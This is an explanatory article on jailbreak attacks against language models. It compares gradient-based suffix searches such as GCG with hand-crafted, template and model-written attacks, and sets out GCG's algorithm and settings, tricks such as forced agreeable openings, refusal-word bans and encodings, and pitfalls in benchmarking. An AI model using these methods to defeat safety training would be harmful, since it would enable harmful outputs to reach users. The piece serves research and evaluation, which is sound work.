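# Gradient-based and hand-crafted jailbreak attacks: how to compare them and what the benchmarks show

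## The two families of attack and the measure used to compare them

A jailbreak attack is a prompt, or a method of producing prompts, meant to get a language model to give help it would normally refuse. Some people run a search program that uses a model's internal numbers to work out what text to add to a request. Others write prompts by hand, trying one story or pretext after another until the model complies. Research on both approaches grew quickly in 2023, and anyone who tests a model's safeguards now has to decide which to use, or how far to trust a published table that compares the two.

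### How models learn to refuse

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Models need safety training because some of that text is objectionable, according to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes two more layers of protection that developers can change without retraining: a system prompt, which gives the model instructions ahead of the conversation, and guardrails, which block undesired outputs.

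A model's ability to produce harmful text seems to survive safety training. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, interpret their results as a sign that this training makes harmful answers less probable but still possible. A jailbreak attack is an attempt to make them more probable.

NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack that a system's own user sends through the ordinary prompt to get round restrictions on the model's output. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to turn the system against its user, for instance to steal private data. Some studies mix the two, including one discussed below.

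Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak attack formally. An attacker takes a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that the model would refuse and applies a transformation $T$ to get the jailbreak prompt $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The model returns an answer $R$, and a judge (a rule, a classifier, another model or a person) decides whether $R$ fulfils the intent of $P_{harm}$. Xu and colleagues do not show the judge $P_j$, because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that the original intent no longer shows. In this scheme, the two families of attack differ only in how they arrive at $T$.

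### The families and the kinds between them

In a gradient-based attack, a program searches for the jailbreak text using the gradients of a model whose weights, the numbers set by training, the attacker has. The gradients estimate how a small change at each position in the prompt would alter the probability of a chosen output. Most of these methods descend from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced. GCG leaves the request unchanged and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in their experiments, which the search alters until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The suffix is usually gibberish. It can also be universal, meaning that it works for many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix over 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 others.

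Hand-crafted attacks are written by people, who need only a chat window. The best-known examples belong to the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) series, in which the user asks the chatbot to play a character free of restrictions. Other hand-crafted attacks build up to the request gradually over several turns.

There is a decent argument for including both families in a test. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss inputs that look unnatural but work very well, and searches with access to the weights find them. But people have come up with multi-turn conversations, requests phrased in the past tense and requests split into pieces. Automated methods do not naturally arrive at these strategies, which transfer well between models.

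Much of what studies test lies between the two families. A template attack is a fixed frame, usually written by a person, into which any request can be inserted. DAN prompts work this way, so the line between templates and hand-crafted attacks is thin, but it matters for measurement. A template contains what worked against some model when it was written, whereas a person attacking a model directly can change the prompt after a refusal. A low score for ten old templates is therefore weak evidence about what a determined person could do. Nasr and colleagues object to safety evaluations that reuse fixed sets of old prompts for much the same reason.

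In model-written attacks, a second language model drafts the prompts. In PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) presented in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, an attacker model receives an objective and writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the result. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and writes another prompt. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations in parallel with at most three rounds in each, so a single request could use up to 90 prompts. The Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) of Mehrotra and colleagues extends PAIR and, like PAIR, computes no gradients. Its attacker model writes several variations in each round, an evaluator model removes those unlikely to work before the target receives them, and only the best-scoring of the rest are used to start the next round. Removing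 the branching lowered TAP's success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%, and removing the pruning nearly doubled the number of queries it needed.

Genetic search is harder to classify. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hand-written prompt of the DAN type and has a language model reword it into a population of variants. It scores each variant by the probability that the target opens with an agreeable phrase, which GCG also tries to raise. It keeps the best variants, swaps sentences among the rest, has the language model reword some of them, and spreads the words that appear in high-scoring prompts. The method keeps the text readable and uses no gradients, but it needs probabilities that a chat window does not show. Both Xu and colleagues and Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, list it as requiring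 full access to the model.

A second method with the same name appeared in the same month. This attack, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *AutoDAN*, does use gradients. It builds its suffix one token at a time from left to right, picking tokens that both raise the chance of an agreeable answer and look probable as ordinary language, so a person can read the suffix. A row marked only "AutoDAN" in a results table could refer to either method, so the citation needs checking.

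Hybrid attacks combine a hand-written template with an automated search. One example, which Chu and colleagues label LAA, starts with a template and then runs a random search over a suffix, keeping each change that raises the probability of the answer the attacker wants.

| Kind of attack | Who or what writes the text | Access needed to develop it | What the text looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based: GCG | A search program that follows gradients | A model's weights | The plain request plus a suffix, usually gibberish |
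| Gradient-based: AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues | A search program that follows gradients and also scores readability | A model's weights | The plain request plus a readable suffix |
| Hand-crafted | A person, in one prompt or over a conversation | Prompts and answers | Ordinary prose |
| Template: DAN | A person, once; each new request goes into the frame | Prompts and answers | The same frame every time, often a role-play |
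| Model-written: PAIR, TAP | Another language model, revising after each answer | Prompts and answers | Ordinary prose, different for each request |
| Genetic search: AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues | A program that recombines a hand-written prompt, with a language model to reword it | Output probabilities; studies class it as white-box | Readable prose close to the starting prompt |
| Hybrid: LAA | A person writes the template, a random search the suffix | Output probabilities | A readable template plus a searched suffix |

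No standard grouping exists. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, sort attacks first by access to the model, which separates GCG from templates and model-written prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) has a similar three-way split. Chu and colleagues, however, group GCG, PAIR and TAP as "feedback-based" attacks because all three revise a prompt in response to some signal, and Xu and colleagues group GCG with the genetic AutoDAN. A category average in one study may therefore have no counterpart in another, so it is safer to compare individual methods.

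### "Automated" does not mean "gradient-based"

Comparing automated with manual attacks is different from comparing gradient-based with hand-crafted ones, though the two comparisons are easy to confuse in this literature. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a platform where users try to break 30 protected language-model systems. (Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it.) Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, where a case is one user's work on one challenge.

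The users in this study could only send prompts and read replies, so they had no gradients of the target to follow, and the result doesn't show how well gradient-based attacks work. Automation here meant using scripts to make many attempts. An automated session averaged about 472 attempts and a manual one eight. In one case a script sent 614 prompts to a chatbot meant to protect a database table. The last prompt got the contents out, and it was a short, plain request with the table's name misspelt, which a patient person could have typed. Mulla and colleagues distinguish how an attack is carried out from the technique it uses, and they report that even techniques usually associated with human creativity did 37.1 percentage points better when a script carried them out.

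The gap may have other causes. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions, and people who can write such scripts may be better attackers anyway. In many of the challenges, the attacker has to extract a hidden password or a database entry, which is closer to prompt injection than to making a harmful request. The study is useful evidence about persistence but has no bearing on gradient-based attacks.

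*AutoRed* (2025) groups the instruction sets it compares into human and automated. None of the four existing methods in the automated group (CodeChameleon, ReNeLLM, Jailbroken and GPTFuzzer) is gradient-based. Chao and colleagues use "automated" more broadly, for both GCG and PAIR, which they compare with human-written templates from a website. NIST's category of "optimization-based" attacks includes searches with and without gradients.

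Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish attacks by whether they run without human supervision, whether they need only query access, and whether their prompts have a natural meaning. GCG runs without supervision, but it needs the model's gradients and its prompts have no natural meaning. A DAN template needs only query access and has a natural meaning, but it depends on human work. PAIR has all three properties. When a paper claims that automation beats human effort, readers should check whether any of the attacks it tested computes gradients, and on which model.

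### Access, transfer and the success rate

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while one with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the service also returns scores for the possible next tokens or only text. A hybrid attack such as LAA can use those scores, but stalls when a service withholds them.

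An attacker can use a gradient-based attack against a closed model by developing a suffix on a source model, whose weights are public, and then sending it to a different target model. This is called a transfer attack. In a direct attack, the source and target are the same model. Hand-crafted prompts can also transfer, but attackers seldom need them to, since a person can usually test prompts on the target itself.

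Nearly every comparison reports an attack success rate (ASR). Nguyen and colleagues give a common form of it. For $n$ requests, with at most $K$ answers collected for each,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests with at least one answer that the judge passes}}{n}.$$

Suppose a tester tries ten requests and collects three answers to each. The judge counts five of the 30 answers as successful attacks, and these come from four different requests. The ASR is 4/10, or 40%. Some studies count answers instead and would report 5/30, or about 17%, on the same data. The gap can be much wider in practice. On Crucible, 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, while users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they attempted. As Nguyen and colleagues stress, either figure also depends on the judge, the number of attempts and the model's settings.

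The success rate of a transferred attack also depends on the choice of denominator. Chao and colleagues ran GCG directly on Vicuna, a chat model with public weights, and it succeeded on 56% of 100 requests. They then sent the successful prompts to two closed OpenAI models, where 57% worked on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. These two percentages are shares of the 56 successes, so they can't be compared directly with the 56% on Vicuna. Out of the original 100 requests, about 32 worked on GPT-3.5 and about two on GPT-4.

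Practitioners already have views on which family deserves the effort. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write from experience at Microsoft that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones or better, that gradient methods typically need full access, which most commercial systems do not give, and that hand-made jailbreaks circulate on forums far more widely than suffixes. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. These judgements are informed, but the Microsoft lessons come from practice rather than a controlled comparison, and the lack of access to commercial systems is little evidence of what a gradient search would find in a model that anyone can download. That leaves two questions that need separate evidence: which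 family finds more failures in a model whose weights are available, and which works better against a model whose weights are not.

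## How a gradient-based attack searches for a prompt

Both questions depend on what a search can do with a model's weights. Many benchmarks use GCG as their standard gradient-based attack. It defines a numerical score for any suffix, then changes the suffix one token at a time to improve that score.

### The target opening and the loss

Zou and colleagues search for a prompt that makes the model open its reply with "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They target this opening because a program can't search directly for a helpful answer, since a harmful request has many possible answers and no simple formula identifies them. They expect a model that has started to agree to go on to answer.

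Using a complete answer as the target would tie the search to one wording when the model might be more likely to produce many others. The single word "Sure" would be too loose a target, since a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely. A target that also restates the request keeps the model on the subject.

Let $x$ be the whole prompt, suffix included, and let $t_1, \dots, t_H$ be the tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

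$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t_1, \dots, t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 means the model would produce the opening about 10% of the time, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%. To compute the loss, the program places the target opening after the prompt, runs the model once, and reads off the probability of each target token, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

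### One step of the search

A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 640,000 single-token replacements. That is far too many to test at every step, so GCG uses the gradient to narrow them down.

Gradients describe the effect of small changes, but the program can only replace one whole token with another. To get around this, it writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model turns this vector into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token internally. The program then differentiates the loss with respect to the entries of the one-hot vector as if they could take fractional values. One backward pass gives a number for every token in the vocabulary at every suffix position. The more negative the number, the more switching to that token should lower the loss.

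Each step then runs as follows, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used:

1. Compute the gradient for all 20 suffix positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient.
3. Build 512 candidate suffixes. Each one copies the current suffix, picks a position at random, and puts in a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
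5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and discard the others.

They repeated this 500 times. The search is "greedy" because it takes the best candidate at each step, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differs mainly in choosing a single position before each step and testing replacements only there. This difference had a large effect when Zou and colleagues tried to make models output exact strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

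### Why the candidates need re-scoring

The gradient gives a linear estimate of how replacing a token changes the loss. If $g_{i,v}$ is the gradient's value for token $v$ at position $i$, then replacing the current token $x_i$ with $v$ should change the loss by about $g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. *GlitchMiner* (2024) makes this criticism and notes that GCG compensates by testing large batches. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a more specific bias in the estimate, which combines how well the direction of a replacement matches the one that lowers the loss with how far away the replacement is. A distant token in a partly wrong direction can therefore outrank a nearby token in the right direction.

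A toy model shows both problems. Suppose the request is to name a colour and the target opening is "Blue". The suffix has two tokens, and the vocabulary has only four: cup, sea, sky and hat. Each embedding is a single number (0 for cup, 1 for sea, 2 for sky, 5 for hat), and the loss depends on the first token's number $a$ and the second token's number $b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1 + 0.1\,(a + 2b - 5)^2.$$

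The search starts from "cup cup", where the loss is 2.6 and the model says "Blue" about 7% of the time. The slope there is −1 for each unit of $a$ and −2 for each unit of $b$, which gives these predictions:

| Replacement | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| sea in first position | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| sky in first position | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| hat in first position | −2.4 | 0.1 |
| sea in second position | 0.6 | 1.0 |
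| sky in second position | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| hat in second position | −7.4 | 2.6 |

Three of the predictions are impossible, since a loss below zero would mean a probability above 1. With two tokens shortlisted per position, "sky" and "hat" make the list for both positions. Suppose the search samples three of those four candidates and misses "hat" in first position. Re-scoring gives losses of 1.0, 0.2 and 2.6, so the search keeps "cup sky", and the chance of "Blue" rises to 82%. A method that relied on the gradient alone would have put "hat" in second position, overshot, and failed to lower the loss.

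In the next step, the best change would be to put sea in first position, which would give a loss of 0.1. But the gradient still ranks hat and sky above sea, so sea does not make the shortlist.

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four open models, using 15 harmful requests and three random seeds for each. It limited every run to roughly the computation of one original GCG run and ranked the methods by the lowest loss they reached. HotFlip, a 2018 method that takes the gradient's first choice without re-scoring, did significantly worse than every other method. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5. RAL, which replaces the gradient with random numbers but still re-scores its candidates, averaged about 5, and its difference from GCG was not statistically significant.

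The gradient still has some value. PAL, which uses gradients, came first with an average rank of about 3, significantly ahead of RAL, a simplified version that doesn't use them. However, the two methods also test different numbers of candidates per step.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured the noise directly on a different task, finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among the shortlisted replacements that helped, high gradient ranks were hardly more common than low ones, but the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that replaces the computed gradient with a learned guess. This can work because the method still uses the true loss to make the final choice.

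The name "gradient-based" is slightly misleading about where the attack's strength comes from. Much of the benefit of having the model's weights is that the attacker can compute an exact loss for an enormous number of candidate prompts.

### What a search costs

At the settings above, optimizing one suffix takes 512 × 500 = 256,000 loss evaluations and 500 gradient computations. Each step tests only about a tenth of the 5,120 shortlisted replacements. The attacker can run all of this on their own hardware, without having the model write an answer. The 256,000 evaluations are therefore not comparable to the up to 90 prompts that PAIR may send for one request, because the evaluations are not attempts on the target.

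Running time depends heavily on the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 500 steps of GCG on Gemma 3 12B with two implementations on the same type of graphics processor. Their own implementation took about 60 minutes and a popular alternative took about 149, with nearly the same final loss. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports about 64 hours on an A100, a data-centre processor, to produce 100 suffixes for each of three models, or roughly 13 minutes per suffix. Researchers testing hundreds of requests on several models are therefore tempted to use fewer candidates or steps, which produces a weaker attack under the same name.

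### One suffix for many requests

To make a universal suffix, GCG adds up the gradients and the losses over several requests. It uses the summed gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and the summed loss to choose among the resulting suffixes. Zou and colleagues first scale each gradient to the same length so that no single request dominates. They got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones than by starting with all the requests at once. GCG can also sum over several models if they split text into tokens in the same way, and Zou and colleagues did this to make suffixes intended to transfer to other models.

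They tested this on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that they built for the purpose. A suffix optimised over 25 requests for Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of 100 new ones, and one optimised the same way for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84%. Suffixes optimised separately for individual requests succeeded on 99% with Vicuna but only 56% with Llama-2. The shared suffix did better on Llama-2, but it also used far more computation, so the 84% and 56% reflect very different budgets. The search scores every candidate on every active request, so 500 steps with all 25 active throughout would take 6.4 million evaluations. In *Sockpuppetting*, one universal suffix took about five A100-hours on average.

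*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that summing the losses also has a drawback. The loss for a request stays above zero even after the suffix works on it, so the search keeps optimizing for easy requests while hard ones lag behind. The average loss can therefore look good even when the loss for some requests has barely fallen.

### Why some suffixes are universal

A suffix can be universal even when the search used only one request. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. The settings were the same throughout, so the difference had to come from the suffixes themselves.

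Ben-Tov and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones inside a language model. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to those fixed tokens. Nearly all the attacks then failed, whereas blocking the suffix's other connections only occasionally stopped an attack. In a second experiment, they paired failed attacks with successful ones for the same request. When they copied the attention output at the fixed tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, the model complied in most cases.

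They also measured how far the suffix dominates at the last token before the answer. If $y$ is the attention output there and $y_{suffix}$ is the part that comes from the suffix, the dominance score is

$$D = \frac{y_{suffix} \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including hand-crafted jailbreak text. Because the scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1, the harmful request itself had correspondingly little influence. Across 350 suffixes, a suffix's dominance in one middle-to-late layer had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which it worked.

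The blocking and copying experiments are strong evidence that this route matters for GCG suffixes. But the correlation is moderate, so dominance explains only part of why some suffixes reach further than others, and most of the detailed work used one small model. Attempts to build stronger attacks from this finding have had mixed results. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards capturing attention, which raised the average reach of single-request suffixes from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 2B, with gains on two other models. Ben-Tov and Sharif later tested a similar term on Gemma 3 12B and found no consistent improvement.

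### How the search goes wrong

The most common problem is that the loss falls but the model gives no useful answer. The loss covers only the opening of the answer, and a model can produce that opening and then refuse. Ben-Tov and colleagues saw this often enough to give it its own category, for answers that promise help and decline in the next sentence. A judge that looks only for agreement at the start would count these as successes, so someone has to read the rest. More computation doesn't necessarily help. *Snare* (2026) describes a test on a model with a defence against suffixes, where going from 1,000 to 4,000 steps kept lowering the loss but the success rate stayed at 0%. Loss is more useful for comparing search methods. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, the ranking by loss agreed closely with the ranking by harmful answers (a rank correlation of 0.90).

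A second problem is that the model may not receive the tokens the search chose. GCG works with tokens, but a user sends text, which the model's software must split into tokens again. If the search has put "sun" next to "flower", the software may read "sunflower" as one token, and the model receives a suffix that the search never scored. The sign of this problem is an attack that works when the experimenter feeds in tokens directly but fails when the same text is sent as a string. GCG code usually guards against it by converting each candidate to text and back to tokens, then dropping those that change. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that GCG's filter lets all the candidates in a batch through if every one of them changes. Recomputing the loss from the final string is a simple check.

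Finally, two runs with identical settings can end in different places, because the search samples candidates at random and keeps whichever looks best. Cardoso and colleagues restarted GCG several times from the same text in their feature-finding task, and the gap between the best and worst run was typically a fifth of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. The starting text also mattered, with fluent text beating random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A single run per request is therefore an unreliable measurement. Attackers can keep the best of ten runs, but a fair comparison must then give hand-crafted attacks an equivalent allowance.

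### Does it work on larger models?

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models of very different sizes, ten times per request with different seeds. They judged the answers by checking for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and, separately, by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each answer was harmful.

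| Model | Parameters | AdvBench, refusal phrases | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Harmful coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | not reported | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed less often as models grow, and suggest that larger models have more complicated loss landscapes in which good suffixes are harder to find. Success rates do fall with size in their results, but this is weak evidence for a general rule, because the three models come from different developers and had different safety training. On coding requests, the rates for the two smaller models are nearly the same. Zou and colleagues reached 99% on a Vicuna model seven times the size of the Llama model here, which suggests that safety training can matter more than the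 number of parameters.

The search was also weak. To save compute, Tan and colleagues used 100 candidates per step and 200 steps, which makes 20,000 loss evaluations per suffix, about 8% of the original setting. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a target opening of "Sure, here is" may suit it badly. The 4.0% is best read as the result of a reduced GCG run on that model. A full-strength search, which this experiment didn't run, might do much better.

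### What later versions change

Researchers have modified nearly every part of GCG, and the name a paper gives its method often doesn't indicate which part changed. Some versions change the objective. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* replaces the fixed opening with a goal based on the meaning of the answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a target opening closer to the model's own wording raised the median reach of suffixes more than 1.5 times, while new loss formulas alone brought no consistent gain. Other versions change the starting point. In the same test, starting from hand-written text instead of random tokens more than doubled the median, though results varied more from run to run. A third group changes the search. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, choose more selectively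 which positions to alter, and report 74% success on Llama-2-7B-Chat against 54% for GCG, in about two-thirds of the time. Xiao and colleagues split the usual 500 steps into many short runs and continue only the promising ones, which raised success on the same model from 43.7% to 78.7%. *Claudini* (2026) reports that search methods written by AI agents outperformed 33 published ones under equal computation. A benchmark that includes only the original GCG therefore probably understates what gradient-based attacks can now do.

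The largest gain in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, however, came from putting the suffix inside a jailbreak template that people had written. Every resulting prompt then scored above 60% on average over 100 new requests. They also tested the template with a meaningless string of exclamation marks in place of the suffix, and concluded that most of the success came from the template rather than the search. A high score for a hybrid attack is therefore weak evidence for gradient search unless the study also reports that comparison.

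## How hand-crafted and template attacks are made and collected

People wrote the template in that test, and they wrote most of the prompts that published benchmarks count as hand-crafted. A researcher who runs GCG knows its settings and how much compute it used, but evaluators usually receive a hand-crafted attack as text, with little record of how many earlier drafts failed or which model its author was targeting.

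### Where the prompts come from

People did much of the early work as a hobby. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun. A few prolific contributors kept public collections that model developers also used. Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but they recruited people who posted openly about it, so their sample may underrepresent people with malicious intentions, who had good reason not to post.

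Nasr and colleagues break manual attacks into four steps: propose a prompt, score the result, select the promising attempts and update the strategy. GCG follows much the same loop, using the loss as its score. A human attacker has only the model's reply to work from, but can read a refusal and guess what triggered it.

People share many hand-crafted jailbreaks online. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared over about a year on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets. Users of those platforms had identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared jailbreak prompts only once, while 28 accounts continued sharing them for more than 100 days. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, compared with 20 for a GCG suffix. A later collection, which Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) released with *SoK: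 Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, has 445,752 entries from 48 sources, though some are plain harmful requests with no disguise.

Developers also pay for attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all five of its biology safety questions without triggering moderation, and OpenAI later raised the reward to $50,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters that screen a model's conversations, describes a similar scheme with eight questions, in which an answer succeeds if it earns at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would get.

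Public competitions draw a wider range of people. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on the original platform of Gray Swan, which tests models for leading developers, was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company's chief executive told Kahn that the best-defended models in its first contest, in 2024, took many hours to break, but that clever contestants could usually do it within about a day. Its latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection, so the winning entries will not be jailbreaks in the sense used here. Gray Swan also runs private contests under non-disclosure agreements, and attacks from those are unlikely to appear in any public collection.

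### Why such prompts work

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations that researchers still use.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* names competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, an attacker might tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then very unlikely to come next. GCG's loss rewards the same kind of opening, so hand-crafted and gradient-based attacks may be exploiting the same weakness.

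Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. The attack worked on 22% of them with an agreeable opening and on 6% with a neutral greeting. A second attack, which banned the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25%, and on none when its rules were reversed. These differences support the explanation, but they amount to only five and eight requests.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a large and varied body of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse, such as a code or a language with little training data. If this is right, some weaknesses should appear only once a model is capable enough to understand such requests. When Wei and colleagues put requests into a standard text encoding, the attack worked on 34% of them against GPT-4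 and 3% against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the question.

The strongest attack in the study combined both ideas and succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models' internals, and they describe their confirmation of the ideas as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two ideas a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons for these failures are not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

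Ten differently worded role-play prompts may all depend on one weakness, and a developer who fixes that weakness can defeat all ten at once.

### From a single prompt to a template

Most shared prompts can't serve as templates. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts from the collection of Shen and colleagues. They excluded 1,036 as single-purpose role-plays, often long stories meant to draw out explicit content. Only 938, about 35%, could be used as templates for any request.

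A tester can easily make the template by replacing the original request, if there is one, with a placeholder where a program can insert each test request in turn. When a prompt had neither a request nor a placeholder, Piet and colleagues added a placeholder and a short linking phrase. Their dataset excludes hand-crafted attacks that run over several turns.

A template can fit a new request badly. Shen and colleagues tried 55 templates on 390 questions, asking each question five times. With GPT-3.5, the average success rate rose from 41.0% for plain questions to 68.5% with a template. But models tended to help with political lobbying even without a template, and on those questions templates lowered the rate from 96.7% to 89.6% with GPT-3.5 and from 98.7% to 72.3% with Google's PaLM 2. GPT-3.5 answered one plain request for campaign emails in detail, but with a template it declined, saying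 that its sole purpose was to satisfy men's desires. The person who wrote that template would have noticed the problem and changed it, but a benchmark script only records a failure.

An attacker who uses one template for every request also can't switch to another attack when that template fails. Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, using 32 requests. The best single attack succeeded on 84% of the requests, but at least one attack worked on each request, so an attacker who could switch between them would have reached 100%.

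Jailbreaks can also lower the quality of a model's answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 attacks as templates to multiple-choice science questions and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Most of the attacks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of them used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Longer attacks generally reduced accuracy more. GCG barely reduced it on any of the models, presumably because it leaves the question in plain words.

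These figures measure how well a model answers under an attack, and an attack that preserves accuracy may still fail to get past a refusal. But they do show that a benchmark is biased if it only checks whether the model complied. Such a benchmark counts a muddled answer to a cipher attack as a full success, which favours elaborate hand-crafted attacks over suffixes, especially on weaker models.

### The selection problems in a collection

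People post the prompts that worked and leave out the others. JailbreakChat, a sharing site that closed in 2024, let users vote on prompts and listed the most popular first. Chu and colleagues used the site's three most upvoted prompts as their entire "human-based" category. This selection favours hand-crafted attacks on the model the voters were using, because their failed drafts are missing, while a GCG score normally counts every suffix that failed. On other models the advantage shrinks and may reverse. About 90% of the jailbreak prompts on FlowGPT, another sharing site, targeted GPT-3.5.

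Shen and colleagues partly checked the size of this bias. They grouped prompts with similar wording and compared the 11 largest groups with 129 prompts drawn at random from the rest. With GPT-3.5, the large groups averaged 68.5% and the obscure prompts 64.4%, so popularity made little difference. But people had chosen to post even the obscure prompts, and nobody knows how the drafts they discarded would have scored.

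Researchers sometimes deliberately select attacks that worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 4,700 prompt injections taken from competition entries. The researchers filtered the entries with a strict judge, then sampled up to five strong attacks for each combination of target behaviour and model. They ran the benchmark on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Models that took part therefore face attacks chosen because they had worked on those models, which makes the others look safer by comparison. Suffixes could introduce the same bias if researchers kept only the successful ones. Comparing attack families is unfair if only one has been filtered this way.

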